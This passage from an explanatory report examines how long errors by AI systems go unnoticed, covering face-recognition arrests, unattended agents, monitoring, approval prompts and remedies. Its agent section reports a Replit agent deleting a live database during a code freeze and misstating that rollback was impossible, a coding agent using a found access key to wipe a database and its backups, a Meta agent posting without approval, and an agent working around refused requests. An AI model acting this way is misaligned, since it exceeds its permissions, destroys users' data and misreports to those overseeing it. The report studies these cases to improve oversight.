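Prosecutors can drop a case without declaring the suspect innocent, so the officer may not learn that the match was wrong. In Williams's case, they reserved the right to charge him again. Nine months after Lipps's release, one of her lawyers said the authorities still hadn't formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

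### The police case and the new rules

Police value face recognition because it can supply a name when an investigation has stalled. Federal investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, together with phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. In Miami, about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024 led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database. These figures support the claim that the software can produce useful leads, though they don't show how many of the crimes police would have solved without it.

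Police departments usually say that a match is only a lead, which officers must corroborate, but this rule has not been enough to prevent wrongful arrests. The state police report that named Williams carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. Detroit adopted the same rule for its own searches in 2019, yet its police arrested Woodruff in 2023. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that officers who heed the warning can make matters worse. For example, a line-up can make a doubtful lead look confirmed.

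Detroit's settlement with Williams sets a stricter rule. Under the policy in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), police can no longer arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up. They also need independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and officers may use the software only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. The evidence requirement is probably the most useful part, because phone data can contradict a match, whereas a second examiner may be fooled by the same resemblance.

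Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest in Detroit after February 2023. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rule works, because other wrongful arrests took years to become public. The settlement also required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between 2017 and August 2023. The auditors had to determine whether independent evidence existed, not whether each person was guilty, so the audit can't provide an error rate either.

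Indiana has followed Detroit with a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police from using the technology. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around their bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. Fargo's police have adopted a formal policy and stopped using results from West Fargo's system, although West Fargo was the department that handled the match correctly, according to the lawsuit.

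Courts may also give officers a stronger reason to check matches. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated matches as leads only. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based solely on an AI match, and refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. If Osorio wins, the detective could be personally liable for skipping a check that the policy required.

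## AI agents that run unattended

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours. Often nobody reads an output before it takes effect, so people discover a mistake only through its consequences. By contrast, a detective who receives a wrong face-recognition match still has to get a warrant and find the suspect, which leaves time for someone to check the match.

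### Silent failures in a personal assistant

Wu's unusually detailed study covers a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as searching saved notes for connections and sending digests to the user. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

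| What failed | Silent for | Why no alarm went off |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's replies arrived empty | 13 hours | Every component worked as designed |
| A component could not find a file and stopped filtering | 5 days | It wrote a warning to a log that nobody read |
| A monitoring script crashed | 7 days | Nothing monitored the monitor |
| Backups to an external drive | 60 days | The diagnostic tools lacked permission to look, and their empty results counted as normal |

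The agent caused the first failure by saving a "task complete" note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software treats any text in that file as an instruction to reply with a fixed code when nothing needs attention, and it removes the code before delivering the reply.

The detection delay for the backups may have been shorter than 60 days. Wu also calls the case a 60-day investigation and describes ruling out six explanations over several weeks, so someone probably knew about the problem long before finding its cause.

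A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents. This is partly because Wu selected silent incidents, and a fault that the tests caught early never became one. But Wu also found that 67 of the checks had run no code for months and had therefore passed every time.

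Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. None could have fully caught an incident, and only two could have given a partial warning. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. Automatic checks are good at catching repeats of a known failure, but somebody has to notice the original failure.

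### How an error page became a news story

In the most striking incident, the assistant turned a technical error into false news:

1. A nightly job asked a language model to pick out noteworthy signals from about 290 notes, and saved the answers.
2. Text from a web page contained a malformed character, which cut off one of the requests. The server rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
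3. The program printed error messages to the same channel as the model's answers, so the job saved them as if they were answers.
4. The job then asked a model to find connections in the saved material. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although there had been no such crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

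If the job had stopped at the second step, the user would have received no digest and could have noticed. Instead, the model produced fluent text, and the failure became a silent error. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important part of the repair was three characters of code that sent error messages to a separate channel.

A news search would have shown within a minute that the story was false, but people who read a digest to avoid following the news have little reason to search. Another of the assistant's digests falsely announced a new release of the user's own project. That mistake was presumably much easier to spot, because the user knew what the project had released.

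Wu's figures come from one system that Wu designed, owns and runs. Claude helped build it, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked how the two classified the failures. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The study also leaves out failures that were obvious from the start, so it can't show what share of the assistant's errors were silent.

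### What monitors miss

Microsoft's records also suggest that automatic monitoring misses many failures of AI systems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers or other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors reported the rest.

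A typical monitor counts failed requests. One that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A request that returns a false or useless answer has technically succeeded, so the monitor doesn't count it. Users often reported these cases.

Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of services, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since 2024. More sensitive monitors would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports for AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services.

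The 38.3% is not comparable with Wu's 70%, because Microsoft's records include loud failures as well as silent ones. Among the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 14.5% mainly involved bad output. The others were slow or unavailable services and failed deployments. The incidents were also not specific to agents. The study supports Wu's more general point that monitoring can show a system as healthy while its users receive wrong answers.

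### Two deleted databases

Some agent errors are obvious. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is allowed to change the live system.

Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes a post from 18 July in which Lemkin says the previous day's work ended with the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered it on day nine of the trial, the day of the post, so the detection delay was probably less than a day.

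Lemkin could not have prevented the deletion by noticing it sooner, because the harm began as soon as the command ran. After that, he could only limit the damage.

The agent then made a second, harder-to-notice error when it told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Replit's documentation described a rollback feature, but Lemkin seemed to believe the agent, as The Stack points out. He later recovered the data manually, but he might have given up on it if he had continued to trust the agent's answer.

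The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this explanation. But an agent's explanation of an error is generated text, not a record of the cause, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with login credentials during a routine task. The agent found an access key stored elsewhere and used it to delete the company's database in nine seconds. The same command erased the backups and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Rental businesses lost access to recent reservations and customer records.

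PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says he alerted the head of Railway, the company that hosted the data, within ten minutes. That was still too late, because Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website but carried out a program's delete commands immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway eventually recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour window to both kinds of deletion. With that window, Crane could have reversed the deletion at once without having noticed it any sooner.

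After Lemkin's loss, Replit also began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. These measures make it less likely that an unnoticed error does lasting damage, but they don't help anyone notice the error sooner.

### Logs, checkpoints and previews

Most agents keep a log of their steps, which can help an engineer find the cause of a known problem. But the log shortens the detection delay only if somebody reads it and recognises the error.

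*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users notice an agent's mistakes. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. In one attempt at another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log.

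The researchers then tried shorter displays. In one test, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The groups were small, so the exact effects are uncertain, but a clearer log evidently doesn't guarantee that users will catch more errors.

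Checkpoints interrupt the agent partway through a task so that the user can review its work. Suppose an agent types the wrong date in step 3 of a 30-step travel booking. A user who checks only at the end finds the error 27 steps later, but a checkpoint after step 10 could reduce that to seven. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model for placing checkpoints where they should save the most time. In the paper's experiment with 48 participants, checkpoints cut the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Checkpoints save time by leaving the user fewer steps to redo, so one after step 10 doesn't help with an earlier step that can't be redone, such as paying for the ticket in step 5.

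A preview shows the user a finished change before it takes effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent and hand over the code when they were satisfied. Some of the code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

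Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Across all tasks, participants ran some extra check in 65 of 71 cases. They produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

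Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people using an agent that usually succeeds will soon become less careful again after a failure.

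### Approval before an agent acts

Some agents stop before a risky step and ask the user to approve it. A user who reads the request carefully can catch an error before it causes harm, even if the step is irreversible. Crane says his agent did not ask for confirmation before deleting the database.

People who receive many permission requests often stop reading them. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, but it does mean that they get used to clicking "approve". If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading makes the right choice 999 times.

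Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch a dangerous request. Partway through each coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

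As in other planted-error experiments, the testers had little to lose but knew someone was evaluating them, so real users might do better or worse. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic filter. The filter blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

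Users seem to pay more attention to requests that are rarer and easier to understand. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because some of them probably just want a different design.

Users may learn very little about what a command will do from the request to run it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what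 the command would do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for approval, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. It recommends that requests show whether the user can undo a step, with stronger warnings for steps that are hard to reverse. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, as one interviewee found when they refused several and the agent carried on with a different approach.

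It is also hard to know in advance which steps need approval. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive company and user data they weren't allowed to see, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta says that nobody mishandled user data and that further checks by the employee who followed the advice would have prevented the incident. A rule requiring approval only for deleting or changing data would not have covered the forum post.

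Approval also works better for dangerous commands than for false statements. A user who reads a request to delete a live database has good reason to refuse it. If Wu's assistant had asked for approval before sending its digest, the user would only have seen the same plausible story about Hugging Face slightly earlier.

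## Which factors lengthen or shorten the delay

The owner of an AI agent may notice a deleted database within minutes but never notice that a news digest was false. Delays also vary widely in most of the other seven cases in the table. The table's delays come mostly from errors that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably understate how long errors last on average.

| Case | Typical delay | When consequences appear | Who sees them | Effort to check | User's knowledge | Other checks | Can the step be undone? |
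|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | Mostly unknown | Often never | The user, if anyone | Minutes for a fact | Often low | None | Usually |
| Program code | Seconds to years | Seconds to years | Developers, customers, attackers | Low for crashes, high for security holes | High | Tests, colleagues | Code yes, stolen data no |
| Court filings | Weeks | At the ruling | Both sides | A minute or two per case | High | Opponent, judge | Usually, until the ruling |
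| Drafts that doctors sign | Minutes to years | Hours to years | Patients, later doctors | Low for a dose, high for an omission | High | Rare | Until someone acts on them |
| Mammograms | Weeks for a false alarm, months or years for a missed cancer | The same | The woman, often another hospital | High | Very high | Sometimes a second radiologist | Recall yes, lost time no |
| Medical advice to the public | Mostly unknown | Days to months, if at all | The user | Another source or a doctor | Low | A doctor, if the user sees one | Sometimes |
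| Face recognition | Months | At the arrest | The suspect | Often low | Little about the suspect | Supervisors, witnesses, prosecutors | Charges yes, time in jail no |
| Unattended agents | Minutes to two months | Seconds for a deletion, perhaps never for false news | Owners, customers | Minutes, if anyone looks | Varies | Often none before the step | Only with backups or a waiting period |

### Why no single factor explains the delay

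The delay doesn't depend mainly on how much effort it takes to check an output. Lawyers can catch an invented court case with a search that takes a minute or two, yet many don't search before filing, and their opponents often don't either. Police could have cleared most of the wrongly arrested suspects with similarly simple checks.

Being able to check an answer easily shortens the delay only if users have a reason to check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with another source, whereas people who use other decision-support software often can't check its output before they have to decide. That should let users catch a chatbot's medical mistakes much sooner than radiologists learn of a missed cancer, but most people in the small survey of chatbot users had not checked the health information they received.

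Users may be more likely to check AI outputs when they see others doing so. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which users influence each other. Making checks easier did not reduce the harm from bad decisions, because the simulated users still followed others who relied on unchecked answers. When they could see others checking, nearly all of them began to check. The simulation involved no real people, and its result depends on how strongly it assumes that people copy each other.

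Expertise helps users catch wrong AI outputs, but experts still miss many. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists misread fewer mammograms than beginners did, but they still misread more than half. The doctors who reviewed drafted replies missed two thirds of the faulty ones.

Experts may not think to check the part that is wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed a language model's answers to scholarly questions. The model invented citation details, such as page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. The experts rarely noticed such details, and one did so only because their own name was wrong. Five experts found them when given a list of error types to look for. The group was very small, but the result suggests that experts catch more errors when they know what kinds to expect.

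There is little evidence that people check AI outputs more carefully when more is at stake. In the table, the cases where serious errors got through include arrests and prescriptions. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tested the idea directly and found no significant difference between people facing higher and lower stakes. If anything, those with more at stake tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

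Adding checkers does little if they all rely on the same evidence. When pairs of radiologists saw the same AI output, they found fewer cancers than without it. If facial recognition software selects a lookalike, a witness who picks that person from a line-up repeats the software's mistake. The checks that exposed errors usually drew on separate evidence, such as the legal databases that Avianca's lawyers searched or the bank records that placed Angela Lipps in Tennessee.

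Noticing an error quickly isn't always enough to prevent harm. Jer Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes of his agent deleting the company's database, but that was too late to prevent an outage. Avianca's lawyers took 14 days to report the invented cases, which was still early enough to keep the cases from influencing the ruling. People therefore catch a larger share of errors before they cause harm when they notice them sooner or when the harm starts later, as it does with a 48-hour wait before a deletion becomes final.

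Much of the remaining variation in delay depends on who sees the consequences. Robert Williams knew at once that he was the wrong man, but the police took another day to accept it. A woman with a missed cancer may go to a different hospital, so the radiologist who cleared her never hears about it. In both cases someone knew about the error, but the person who had relied on the AI either didn't hear about it or wasn't convinced.

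### What feedback changes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when users do receive that information. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time for some participants, half the time for others and never for the rest. They used the fifth question to measure how much influence the chatbot still had.

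| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, with feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Persuaded, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon stopped believing a chatbot that was always wrong. Without feedback, a chatbot's record had no reliable effect on whether participants believed it, even after four wrong answers in a row.

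The researchers chose hard questions and told participants not to look up the answers. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants could seldom recognise a bad argument from their own knowledge. Both conditions made bad arguments harder to spot, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness and doesn't check the answer is in a similar position.

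Feedback in this experiment arrived immediately and concerned a single answer. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines a situation in which the cause of a bad result was less clear. The 26 participants played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many of five aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players decided once a minute for up to seven minutes, so the final score reflected a series of decisions.

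Users can learn from feedback that something went wrong without learning which output was at fault. In one study, players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss, or blamed the wrong adviser. The sample was small and included only people who play video games, though the man who ate bromide made a similar mistake when he blamed his neighbour for his symptoms.

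People also use a system less after seeing it make errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

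The effects of failures on simple and complex diagrams differed by only about a cent, which could be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at easy tasks is hard to predict.

Participants saw every failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people notice errors. But if users judge a tool by the errors they see, a tool whose errors are mostly silent will keep their trust, and they will have less reason to check it.

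### Highlighting likely errors

Software can also direct a reader's attention before any harm occurs. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and MIT. The 140 participants were all research professionals at Accenture (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They had 70 hours to write summaries of two company profiles using text from ChatGPT, and could consult any source.

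One group received plain text. A second group saw possible errors in orange and a list of likely omissions in blue. A third group saw both of these, plus purple marks on text that matched the prompt or other sources.

Participants with plain text found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% in the second group and 48% in the third. The plain-text group also missed 31% more errors than the other groups on the first summary and 10% more on the second. The article doesn't give the number of errors behind those percentages, so they can't be converted into a catch rate.

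People had helped to prepare the marks, so this tested good highlighting rather than an existing product. The researchers also left some errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report how many of these each group caught. That result would be important because readers may assume that unmarked text is safe. Radiologists may have made a similar assumption when software failed to mark a cancer.

All three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of what errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline takes this as a sign that users overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could also mean that highlighting helps people find the marked errors without teaching them to find others, in which case the benefit would end once the highlighting was removed.

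How well highlighting works in practice depends on how many errors software can find. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector based on a language model marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as false (74.9%). GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the 2,524 misses to mistakes by the human labellers. If those passages were not false, the detector found about 89% of the rest. The remaining misses were mostly overgeneralisations and unsupported details, which a human reader could easily overlook too.

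Omissions are much harder for software to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested automatic checkers on AI-written medical notes with planted errors. The best versions found 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions. In an earlier study, doctors who reviewed notes without the source document found about a quarter to a third.

The omissions in the Accenture experiment were easier to find because each was a piece of text in the prompt that did not appear in ChatGPT's answer, so software can detect them by comparing the two texts. Finding medical omissions requires deciding which parts of a conversation matter, so hospitals shouldn't expect highlighting to triple the number their doctors find.

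### Withholding wrong predictions

A system can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the user. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people will then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

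The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each disease had its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

The clinicians handled three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six involved predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only decisions with potentially harmful predictions.

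| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still undertreated more patients than they had without AI, and about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. The rise in undertreatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, though the difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance.

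Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases for which the system still showed a prediction. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but by only two points among those who had. Experience might therefore solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was not designed to compare the two groups.

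The experiment also tested withholding under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong one. Software in a real hospital would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would show some of the wrong ones with apparent confidence.

### Warnings, sources and explanations

The simplest remedy is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service assistant or an employer's information tool. It found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it examined.

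In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI influenced them as much as before.

Blanchard and colleagues describe three steps at which a failure could explain such results. A user has to suspect an answer, check it, and then act on what the check shows. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca, checked an invented case by searching for it, but cited it even though he found nothing. A warning addresses only the first step. Most of the studies in the review measured only whether people relied on the answer, so they can't show which step failed.

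More specific help seems to work better. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Similarly, scholars in the small study found invented citation details once they had a list of possible errors.

Explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, as one study in the review found. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the increase in reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and people's decisions became no more accurate overall. An explanation often adds text for readers to agree with without giving them an independent fact to check.

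Customers have a particular reason to trust a company's own chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The correct policy was elsewhere on the same website, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of such chatbots in real use, so nobody knows how often customers notice similar mistakes before paying. They also note that companies often advertise these systems as reliable, which may cancel out any warning about errors.

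### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Time | False alarms | Lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting errors and omissions | No significant increase | Depends on the detector | Readers may trust unmarked text more, though this is untested |
| Highlighting supported text as well | 43% more on one task, 61% on the other | Depends on the detector | No more omissions found |
| Withholding predictions | Not reported | About 11% of withheld predictions were correct | More undertreatment than without AI |
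| General warnings | Almost none | The same warning appears on right and wrong answers | Little evidence of any |
| A waiting period before deletion | Up to 48 hours before a deletion is final | None | Unwanted data stay in storage longer |

False alarms limit how sensitive a checker can be. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best versions found 24.6% of omissions with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, and 36.9% with false alarms on 6.2%. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an important omission, the less sensitive version would find about 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 sound notes. The more sensitive version would find 12 more but also wrongly flag 32 more sound notes.

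If only 10 of the 1,000 notes had an omission, the sensitive version would find about four and wrongly flag 61. A doctor would have to reread about 15 sound notes for each omission found, and might soon ignore the flags. Both detection and false alarms rose steeply when the researchers ran the checkers on real notes, so a hospital would have to measure these rates on its own records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict for companies that monitor AI systems, because staff have to review each alert.

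Greater caution can also make people reject good advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of its wrong advice (9.7% of all trials) and about 28% of its right advice (20.8% of all trials). They made the appropriate choice about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

More detailed displays raised the share of appropriate choices from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants followed the AI more often. They did not become better at telling right advice from wrong.

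In *Raising the Stakes*, people who deliberated longer were more likely to reject both wrong and right advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer, highlighting and a less direct style of answer each reduced overreliance in some settings, but none generally helped people decide when to rely on the AI.

A measure that only makes users more suspicious can help them catch more errors but still leave them worse off. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a prescription, where accepting one error can do great harm, but not for a recipe. Links to sources and descriptions of known weaknesses look more promising because they help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

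### Who finds errors, according to incident collections

Experiments show what people notice during a session, while collections of real incidents can show who found an error and how long it took to find. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent and estimated how long detection took.

| What failed | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
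| Connections between the model and other software | 10 | 40% | 2 days |
| Safety or legal compliance | 13 | 62% | 3 days |
| The model's behaviour, after an unannounced change | 4 | 50% | 5 days |
| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 100% | 30 days |

The pattern is plausible because an overloaded server produces error messages and a false answer usually doesn't, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Some medians come from only four or five incidents, and monitoring failures are silent by definition. Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second person classified 20 incidents by type but did not check how they were detected.

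The collection also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. Horizon is an example of a long detection delay, but it was conventional software, not AI.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 entries from the AI Incident Database, dated between 2020 and 2026. Organisations' own monitoring had found 24 of the incidents (5%). The other 456 were found through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings. The entries were classified using automatic keyword searches and the database's own categories, so some may be in the wrong group.

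Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least some of the monitoring required by EU law, compared with 5.3% of the others. The comparison is partly circular, because they counted how an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring.

The 5% figure is weak evidence of how many errors organisations find themselves, because a company that quietly finds and fixes an error has no reason to publish it. Suppose that companies find 800 of 1,000 errors and outsiders find the other 200. If 1% of the errors found by companies and 80% of those found by outsiders become public, a collection of public errors will contain 8 found by companies and 160 found by outsiders. Outsiders will account for 95% of the entries, although companies found 80% of the errors.

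In Microsoft's internal records, automatic monitors reported most incidents in the company's generative AI services. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved these incidents faster than those reported by people, partly because monitors often attach links to repair instructions. People's reports were also more likely to go to the wrong team first, with 14.3% changing teams compared with 9.3% of the monitors' reports. But few of the serious incidents involved bad output, so the records can't show that companies catch most false answers.

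Definitions of an incident also differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, whereas the EU's legal definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. They found no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports. A doctor who removes an extra zero from a drafted dose before signing will probably never report the error. Incident collections therefore omit most of the errors that users catch in time, which a catch rate would count as successes.

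## Benchmark accuracy and the errors that get through

Like incident collections, benchmark accuracy can't show how many errors people catch in time. A model with a higher score gives fewer wrong answers on the test, but users won't necessarily miss fewer errors.

### Counting the errors that escape

The number of errors that escape depends on three quantities:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

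Suppose an insurance company uses a model to draft 1,000 letters. The model gets 90% of them right, so 100 contain an error. Staff catch 80 of these and 20 reach customers. The company then switches to a model that gets 96% right. Only 40 letters now contain an error, but the staff have got used to good drafts and catch just 16. The other 24 reach customers, which is 20% more than before, even though the new model makes 60% fewer errors.

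The newer model lets fewer errors through only if

new catch rate > 1 − (old error rate / new error rate) × (1 − old catch rate)

For the insurance company, this gives 1 − (0.10 / 0.04) × 0.20, or 50%. The share of errors the staff catch can fall from 80% to 50% before the switch lets more errors through, but in the example it falls further than that.

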